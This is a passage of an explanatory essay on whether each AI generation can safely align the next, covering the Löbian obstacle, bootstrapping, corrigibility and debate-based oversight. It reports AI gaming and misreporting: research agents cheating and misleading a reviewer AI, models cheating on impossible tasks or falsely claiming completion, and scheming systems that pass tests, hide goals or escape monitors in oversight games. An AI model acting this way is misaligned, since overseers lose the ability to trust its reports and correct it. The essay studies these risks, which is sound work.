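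Another problem is that agents who each trust their successor can put off a task forever. Suppose some agent must press a button at some point, but it does not matter when. Today's agent can prove that tomorrow's agent will either press it or leave it to a later agent that will make sure it gets pressed. It trusts that proof and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. Yudkowsky calls this the *procrastination paradox*. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the underlying theorem that if each theory in an infinite sequence proves that the next is sound, every theory in the sequence contains something false about ordinary numbers.

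*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. It is unclear how much of the real world has these properties.

### Changing what needs approval

Weaver proposes a logic in which the agent reasons about what is *assertible*, a notion separate from what its formal system can prove. He adds an assertibility predicate to arithmetic and gets systems that can, in a sense, verify their own soundness. An agent could then be allowed to delegate to a successor if the right statement is assertible. This changes the standard for acting, and somebody has to decide whether "it is assertible that this successor is safe" is good enough. Weaver also suggests that self-modification might involve restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

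In similar work on programming languages, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes systems that can rewrite themselves only if a "gate" accepts the change. The gate is a small proof checker, like the one that could check each successor. A language model may propose both the change and the proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code when it finds a suitable proof, as an earlier design of this kind.

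Amin has a working example. In the programming language she uses, applying a number to other numbers normally has no meaning. One proposed change makes it mean multiplication, so that "2 3 4" gives 24. The gate accepts this change because everything that worked before still gives the same answer. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, since no valid proof can show that old programs would be unaffected.

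The gate can change too, but only with permission from another gate one level up. This closely resembles the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, in which a stronger level justifies trust in the one below it. So at any given time there is either a top gate that the system cannot change or a further level that somebody has to trust. Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection among her open questions. An AI developer may be quite willing to accept a fixed top gate, but, like the £50 limit, it enforces only what somebody can write down.

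### From proof to probability

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may therefore avoid the obstacle if it acts without proof, as people usually do, and trusts a successor it thinks is very likely to be safe. But Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the paradoxes carry over to early attempts at combining logic with probability.

An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not give a consistent probability to the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half". If it gave 40%, it would know the sentence was true and should give 100%. If it gave 60%, it would know the sentence was false and should give 0%. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can avoid this contradiction if it knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. It gives the sentence exactly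 one half, but cannot tell whether the true figure is slightly above or below. No real computer can run this system.

A later tool, reflective oracles, lets agents have consistent beliefs about themselves and similar agents. But Demski (2024) points out in *Seeking Collaborators* that it works by letting a computation look ahead to any computation's output, including its own. An agent with that power can see what its successor will do, so it no longer needs Vingean reflection.

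*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, accounts more realistically for limited thinking time. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical claims. A share pays £1 if its claim turns out to be true, so its price works as a probability. Each trader is a program that runs reasonably fast. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, its prices have to reflect every pattern that a fast program could exploit.

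One such pattern is that the market's later prices are better than its earlier ones. If today's price didn't reflect this, a trader could profit from the difference. Roughly, this means that a logical inductor's probability for φ today, conditional on that probability being above 90% after another month of computing, is at least about 90%. The inductor does not need to know what it will calculate in that month. The step that failed for the parent assistant was "if my successor proves it, it is true". A logical inductor has a softer version of it, "if my later self is confident, I should be about as confident".

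This result about logical inductors is real progress, but at least three gaps remain between it and a safe successor. First, the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no specified starting point, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Second, the later self is the same reasoning process after more time, which is much easier to trust than a redesigned system. Third, the result covers beliefs about claims, while a successor also has goals and takes actions. An assistant could have excellent reason to trust its successor's beliefs about which foods are salty without knowing whether the successor cares how salty they are.

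### Agents that would rather not change

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses the problem of actions by considering agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value, instead of agents that rely on proof. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time.

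Ordinary decision theories fail this test. Suppose the assistant threatens to drop a supplier if a delivery is late. When a delivery is late, replacing the supplier would cost more than forgiving it, so an ordinary agent forgives. A supplier who foresees this can ignore the threat. The assistant would therefore do better by rewriting itself beforehand into an agent that carries out its threats, so its original way of deciding does not tile.

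*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. The proof is short, but they find the result unsatisfying because one huge calculation settles everything at the start, which leaves no later self to trust.

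In the other version, the agent makes each choice separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can miss the best outcome. For example, suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too and gets $5 instead of $10.

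The authors' main theorem therefore assumes that the agent's choices fit together. It also assumes that:

- a modification changes the response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications;
- forcing a response by modification is worth exactly as much as simply choosing it;
- the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule;
- the agent expects the choice its rule makes later to be worth at least as much as the best option.

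Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors count this as a Vingean result because the agent knows what rule its later choices will follow, but not the choices themselves. They admit that the last assumption is strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would show only that an agent has no reason to alter itself, not that it can build something smarter and keep its goals. The proof works for any goals, including terrible ones. Building a successor is also a permanent change, and the authors expect permanent changes to remain difficult for agents that learn, because such agents never see all the consequences in a finite time. They call their results sketches. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski describes pursuing Garrabrant's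 idea of improving the theorems by letting instances of the agent communicate.

### Does the obstacle matter for systems that learn?

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. That objection is even stronger today. Löb's theorem barely limits the ability of trained systems to build successors, because a language model can help train the next one without first finding a proof in arithmetic.

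Unfortunately, the same is true of the guarantees. A proof-based agent that met the Löbian obstacle would refuse to build a successor, which is frustrating but safe. A trained system might build one on evidence that is encouraging but falls short of proof, and then the earlier calculation about 100 generations applies.

In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions are less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than make the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

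A commenter there suggests avoiding most of the difficulty by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it trains becomes very powerful, which is roughly how deep learning works now. Demski answers that if nobody knows what algorithm the training has produced, nobody can rule out agents inside it with their own views about self-improvement. I think he is right about systems that can act on those views, for example by writing the code that trains the next model. The learning algorithm then stays fixed only as long as people prevent the system from changing it.

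Keeping goals the same may not be enough either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a result in which a system's true performance falls as it improves on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective, even though nothing has modified its goals. For example, if the parent assistant treats "low in salt" as the definition of healthy food, a child that faithfully inherits that definition might fill the trolley with sugary food.

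In 2024, Demski expected it to be a long time before tiling results gave non-obvious practical advice, and he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing them. According to his profile at the mentoring programme MATS, he has since set aside perfecting decision theory to model something closer to what happens at AI companies. He uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.

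## Can each generation of AI align the next in practice?

AI companies plan to rely on evidence of alignment rather than wait for a proof. In a leading proposal, often called *bootstrapping*, people align an AI about as capable as themselves, that AI aligns a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. Relying on evidence avoids the Löbian obstacle, but evidence can mislead, and a mistake in one generation may be passed on to all later ones.

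Jan Leike made the case for bootstrapping in 2023, when he was about to co-lead a large OpenAI project on aligning superintelligence. He said he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. But he argued that people only had to align the next model, which is much easier. If they could do that, an aligned AI as smart as they are could align the one after it. He also thought it was easier to check alignment research than to produce it, just as it is easier to pick a good smartphone than to build one.

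By 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he says the goal is a model that does alignment research as well as human researchers do and that they trust more than themselves. They could follow its work because it would be in their own field. He also argues that if humans could eventually figure out how to align a superintelligence, so could a human-level AI researcher.

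The argument works only if a method of aligning a superintelligence exists. If none does, a million tireless AI researchers will not find one, though they might discover sooner that the problem has no solution.

### Passing the buck

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer calls the crucial step "passing the buck", which he defines as the point when AI agents do most of a developer's AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen without anyone deciding on it. If agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, human approval becomes a formality.

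A developer could give a trusted AI system the whole remaining job of building a safe superintelligence. Or the developer could ask each system only to build a somewhat more capable successor that people can trust with the same job. Clymer thinks repeating this smaller handoff is the most promising way to scale safety, because no system has to align something vastly smarter than itself. A developer could also ask the system whether people should defer to it.

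Clymer compares the AI agents with the people they would replace, who can also leak secrets, miss things and make mistakes. He says passing the buck improves safety if the agents are at least as skilled and trustworthy as those people. This is a sensible way to choose between them, but agents could pass this test and still lose control of their successors if human researchers would have lost control too.

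In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a similar milestone, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product", a phrase he takes from Leike). It means AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that people should aim for this before they aim for an aligned superintelligence, because it is no harder to build and they might manage it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided. An alignment MVP does not have to mean handoff, because people could keep checking its work.

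Carlsmith lists many ways this could fail. No amount of research at the level of the best humans might be enough. If it would be enough, developers might not leave time for it or pay for it. AI systems might be capable of the research, but people might not manage to get it from them safely. Some systems might be *scheming*, meaning that they secretly work towards their own goals, and so sabotage their research or hold back their best ideas. Others might have no such goals but still produce poor work that nobody recognises as poor.

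### Do errors shrink or grow?

The simplest model of a long chain treats each generation as either aligned or not. In the earlier calculation, which used this model, a 99% chance of success per generation gave about a 37% chance of success across all 100. Across ten generations, the chance would be about 90%. For a 99% chance of success across all 100, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 tries.

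This model has no room for repair. A generation whose aims are slightly off counts as a failure, and nothing later can put it right. Suppose instead that alignment is a matter of degree, and let e(n) be the size of the error in generation n's aims. Each generation passes on the error it inherited, multiplied by some number k, and adds a new error d of its own:

e(n+1) = k·e(n) + d

If k is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − k). An error of that size stays the same in the next generation, because k·d/(1 − k) + d = d/(1 − k), and the gap between any other error and that size is multiplied by k each generation. If k is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. The table shows the error over successive generations when the first system has perfect aims and d is 1.

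| | After 3 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 0.5** | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **k = 0.9** | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| **k = 1** | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| **k = 1.1** | 3.3 | 15.9 | about 138,000 |

Suppose the shopping assistant slightly overestimates how much its owner cares about saving money. If it trains its successor to share its estimate, the error passes on unchanged and k is 1. If it has the successor ask the owner what he thinks, and this removes half the error, k is 0.5. But if the successor buys cheap food, sees him eat it, and concludes that he cares even more about saving money than the old assistant thought, k is above 1.

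The dispute about bootstrapping is largely about whether successors correct the errors they inherit (k below 1) or amplify them (k above 1). The first few generations would provide little evidence of which is happening. After three generations, the error is 2.7 for k = 0.9 and 3.3 for k = 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect in something as vague as an AI's aims.

The new errors may also grow from one generation to the next. People get better at patching security holes in software, but new features keep adding more. If more capable systems likewise introduce larger new errors, the total can keep rising even if each generation corrects most of the errors it inherits.

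### The basin of attraction

A well-known argument that k will be below 1 comes from *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017). Most agents would pass on their own preferences, errors included, but Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it is wrong about some of these preferences, it can know that the overseer would like it to get them right. So it would help to find and remove its own flaws, and would build successors that do the same.

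On this view, if builders get close enough to specifying human values, the system will move the rest of the way. Alignment researchers call this a *basin of attraction*. Christiano compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

He thinks getting close enough is feasible because the most important preferences are easy to predict. A system doesn't need a deep understanding of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. More capable systems should be better at predicting this. But if a system obeys only because it thinks it shares people's long-term values, a small difference in those values could turn it into an adversary.

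Being "close enough" also matters. Suppose errors above 8 would make a system stop accepting correction. With k = 0.9 and d = 1, the error would rise towards 10 and pass 8 in the sixteenth generation, even though every generation up to then had corrected a tenth of what it inherited. With k = 0.5, it would never get past 2. A single bad step could also put an end to correction. Engineers can keep improving a space probe's software by radio, but if they send an update that breaks the receiver, the probe can't receive any later updates.

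Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects correction to stall before it reaches the most important flaws. He imagines engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and the steering. After that, every test goes well, and they learn nothing about storms from further tests. They can still succeed if they understand waves, salt and metal fatigue well enough to predict the problems that don't appear on the lake.

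Gillen considers an AI that has run many large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. AI researchers have no good theory of how training affects behaviour in such unfamiliar conditions. When they see bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it, which may remove the cause or may only teach the system to pass the test. For example, a system might behave well because it imagines what an overseer would approve of, but do this only when it expects the overseer to know better. It would stop once it knew more than any person. A corrigible system might not be able to warn anyone about this, because it would also be guessing how it would behave in conditions it has never met.

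In the model, k may be well below 1 for errors that people or AI systems can detect and close to 1 for errors they can't. Detectable errors would then stay small while undetectable ones added up, and test results would look reassuring throughout.

Gillen concludes that this route to a corrigible superintelligence is almost certain to fail. The ship comparison supports a weaker conclusion, since a ship that nobody has tested in a storm may still float. Gillen bases his confidence on imagining how an intelligence might work internally and counting the flaws that every test could miss, and he admits that this method could lead him to overestimate the risk. Bootstrapping also differs from a single long voyage because people would increase the AI's capabilities a little at a time and fix problems along the way. Clymer expects this to help, because more capable systems can also put more work into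 checking. Gillen replies that by then the system may be able to tell when someone is testing it, and could pass the tests without being corrigible.

### What automated researchers have done so far

Developers already rely on AI for much of the routine work. Leike says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing nearly all of his team's research code by the end of 2025. Around that time, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

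Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could do alignment research on its own. They chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its score and what the other agents had tried, and started again.

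The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them so that a method scored above zero only if it improved the model's results on all of them. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

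On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns of conversation. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to each spend up to eight hours developing an idea for one of these problems, covering seven in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no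 better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

One experiment came close to a real bootstrapping step. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index of AI capability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten problems. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

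This is good evidence that a weaker AI can correct a stronger one's errors when people already know what the errors are and how to measure them. But it was one small step, and the early Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the final figure, so part of the gain may come from fitting the audit. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. To measure inherited error, researchers would have to give the AI doing the training a known flaw and check whether its successor has it too.

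Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 (2.4%) involved confirmed cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the winning methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, Opus 4.8 also made the final decision about each suspected case, so the 2.4% includes only what Opus recognised as cheating.

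### Work that people cannot judge

Benchmarks exist for sycophancy, but not for whether a successor is safe enough to build. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that bootstrapping could fail at this step even if no AI is scheming. They describe a chain in which people and one generation of AI agents jointly estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the next generation is deployed and helps to assess the one after it.

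To make this estimate, somebody has to decide how far the results of an honesty test on a weak model apply to a strong one, and how to combine hundreds of imperfect results. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "hard-to-supervise" and "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Training AI agents on human approval teaches them to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

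Some of these mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. People can easily catch that mistake, but others might be subtler. Agents are also not always reliable on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time.

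Combining evidence from several papers can make people far too confident, even if none of the papers contains a mistake. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming. Ten papers then report results that are each three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is still about 5%.

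AI researchers may be especially prone to this, because thousands of them can be copies of one model. A commenter on Leike's essay points out that human scientists correct each other's mistakes partly because different groups make different ones. Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. That would catch mistakes that vary from run to run, but not a blind spot that every copy shares. Models from different developers would help if their blind spots differ.

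Bowkis and colleagues also describe how errors could grow. People now usually design the measures of alignment, and AI agents try to improve the scores. Later, agents may design the measures too. If one generation designs a flawed measure and later generations train their successors to score well on it, each will push further in the wrong direction.

Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can judge. He is most optimistic about work with clear experimental results or formal proofs, because scientists have a good record of evaluating both. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which, like philosophy, people mostly have to evaluate by thinking about whether the arguments are right. Automated researchers could do a lot of the experimental work first and use it to test ways of checking the rest, such as scalable oversight. He isn't sure how much such methods would help,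 and finds it hard to imagine them enabling a typical online gig worker to evaluate new work in string theory.

Leike concedes that his team spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks without much progress. He thinks automated research could succeed anyway, because decisions that need research taste take up very little of his team's time. But that small share of time may understate how much of the research depends on judgement. A researcher who writes code for an experiment also decides what to measure, what to plot and which odd results to ignore. It would be hard to check all of those choices.

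### The first aligned researcher

All of this assumes that people can align the first AI researcher in the chain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about alignment, think that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that people should not trust an AI that exceeds humanity's geniuses until somebody has solved it. Clymer replies that people need only AI agents they can trust with year-long research tasks, and that large numbers of these could do the rest together. His critics doubt that such agents would be safe, because an agent that can run a research project for a year can probably also ask itself why it is following instructions.

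Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, supports automating alignment research but does not think it spares people from doing the hard part. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned. However, he thinks researchers have so far faced only easy versions of the problem, in which people can still understand what the models do and misalignment often shows in the models' written reasoning.

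He is most worried about training AI systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company for years. In early 2024, he put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%. Such training rewards a system for gaining money and influence, and may give it long-term goals of its own. The system would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. Training that rewards only results would stop correcting them, and they could drift a long way without any visible change in behaviour. If such a system built a successor, it would have no interest in passing on human aims.

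According to Hubinger, people may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can align the automated researcher. Research will probably still need a lot of human work when those problems arrive, and a company in a race may run out of time if it leaves them all to the end. Researchers who have never worked on these problems would also struggle to tell whether an AI was handling them well. He, too, wants alignment to be a basin of attraction, but he thinks developers have to create it through careful training. He also wants better tools for examining a model's internals, since a more capable model may be better at acting aligned without being better at hiding its thoughts.

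A simpler objection to bootstrapping, which doesn't depend on how models work, is that companies propose to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a method nobody has used before, when failure could kill everyone. One critic compares them to a space agency that has only wooden rockets and expects somebody to discover a material that won't burn. The usual defence is that less careful companies will build superintelligence anyway. That might justify bootstrapping as the least bad option, but the critic says companies that believe this should admit how dangerous the plan is and push for a worldwide halt.

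This objection could be right even if bootstrapping would probably work, since a four-in-five chance of success is far too low when everyone's life is at stake. Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, but he also thinks it's extremely important to hold back AI capabilities. Delay would give automated researchers time to do the work, and give people time to find out whether errors are shrinking from one generation to the next, which may not be clear from the first few generations.

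## How well can weaker overseers supervise stronger systems?

Errors in a chain of AI systems shrink only if an overseer notices them, and the overseer, whether a person or an older model, will often be less capable than the system it checks. Scalable oversight methods therefore give the overseer an easier task than the system's. For example, a judge might only have to choose between two arguments or check one part of an answer. Each method relies on an assumption about why the easier task is enough.

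### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI through *debate*. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner, which is rewarded in training. The judge does not have to find the answer alone, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

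*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a single step that uses a software library. The dispute soon narrows to which version of the library is in use, which a person can check quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

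If both debaters play perfectly, a weak judge can settle very hard questions this way. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s components could compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion components, that is about 33 bits, or roughly four letters of text.

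Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can quickly determine that it is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so will probably challenge a true one and lose. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it also came up in earlier experiments.

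Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with it. The prover splits a problem into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator's probabilities are, but only if it correctly says whether they are too high or too low.

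In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Nine of them are true and the prover can't find the false one either, so the estimator will probably be off by only 10 percentage points on whichever claim the prover picks. The prover therefore gains very little from the flaw.

The protocol guarantees that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing. It also guarantees that an honest prover wins against any estimator, but only if the prover can answer every smaller question that comes up and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without overturning the majority. A proof that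 needs all 1,000 steps to be right is much less stable, because small doubts about the steps add up.

When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects true answers as well as false ones, which is safe but wastes correct answers. (The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the authors found and corrected.) The guarantee for honest provers also weakens as arguments get deeper. With ten levels of splitting, each as stable as the drug example, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only about one four-millionth of the largest reward in the final round, which might be too small for training to detect.

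### Dividing the work, or trusting the student

*Iterated amplification* and *recursive reward modelling* also break hard problems into easier ones, but without an opponent. In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to several copies of a model and combining their answers. The next model learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the person then uses copies of that model to answer harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, people train a model to act on their judgements, then use it to help them judge the work of a more capable one.

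Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a year of food orders is good for the man with high blood pressure. One helper could add up the salt, another could look for foods that interfere with his pills, and another could predict what he will actually eat. Amplification and recursive reward modelling both assume that a weaker overseer can check the parts and good answers to the parts add up to a good answer to the whole. This is plausible for salt but less plausible for a question like whether a successor is scheming, because people don't know how to combine the evidence for that even when they have all of it.

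*Weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the weak overseer's judgements as they are. Researchers train a strong model on a weak model's answers, mistakes included, and test whether it outperforms its teacher. The method assumes that the strong model already represents the right concept and will learn to apply it more easily than it learns the teacher's mistakes. If a weak teacher mislabels some foods as healthy at random, a strong student can learn to ignore the errors. But if the teacher calls everything low in salt healthy, the student may learn that rule, since it fits every label.

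### Does the truth win debates?

Much of the early evidence for debate came from judges who could not see the text under debate, so the debaters could help by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, using 507 people across five experiments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the right one of two answers 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Accuracy did not improve under *consultancy*, in which a single AI argued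 for one answer and the judge could question it.

This is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but by their own statistical test that rise could be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could also be chance.

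Human judges are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. When one side used rhetoric designed to exploit cognitive biases, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues chose debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. A shift of that size would more than cancel the 7.6-point lead over guessing that Carro and colleagues found, though the two experiments are too different to combine.

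Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the mixed results with AI judges. They had a strong model solve coding and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's view without checking it. Longer debates did no better than a single critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

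All these experiments used models that had already been trained. Supervision is harder during training, because the model gets better at whatever the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

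Kenton and colleagues got this result only after limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic soon won nearly every debate, so they think debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. The word limit solved the problem, but it also stops the critic from explaining anything complicated, and more capable debaters might need other restrictions that nobody has thought of yet.

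### Oversight as a game

These experiments compare a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change across a wide range of gaps in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to catch or stop misbehaviour, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past the Guard. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

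1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, this is 1/2. If the Guard is 400 points weaker, it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the Guard is 800 points weaker, it is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

A model that is more capable in general is not always better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore give each model a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. As general ability increases, they expect skill at a game to stay flat at first, then rise in a straight line, then plateau. Below a certain ability, a model can't really play, so a small improvement makes no difference. Above a much higher one, it already plays as well as anyone could, so more intelligence doesn't help. For example, two superintelligences would always draw at noughts and crosses.

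They found roughly this shape in a simple game where players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. They then had language models play four games that more closely resemble real oversight.

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
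| **Mafia** | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly an enemy | Guard | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Decide whether a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | Houdini | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

The last column is for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Oversight has to work at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. To see when extra steps help, suppose that general ability and skill at the game rise at the same rate, and that the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

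| | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
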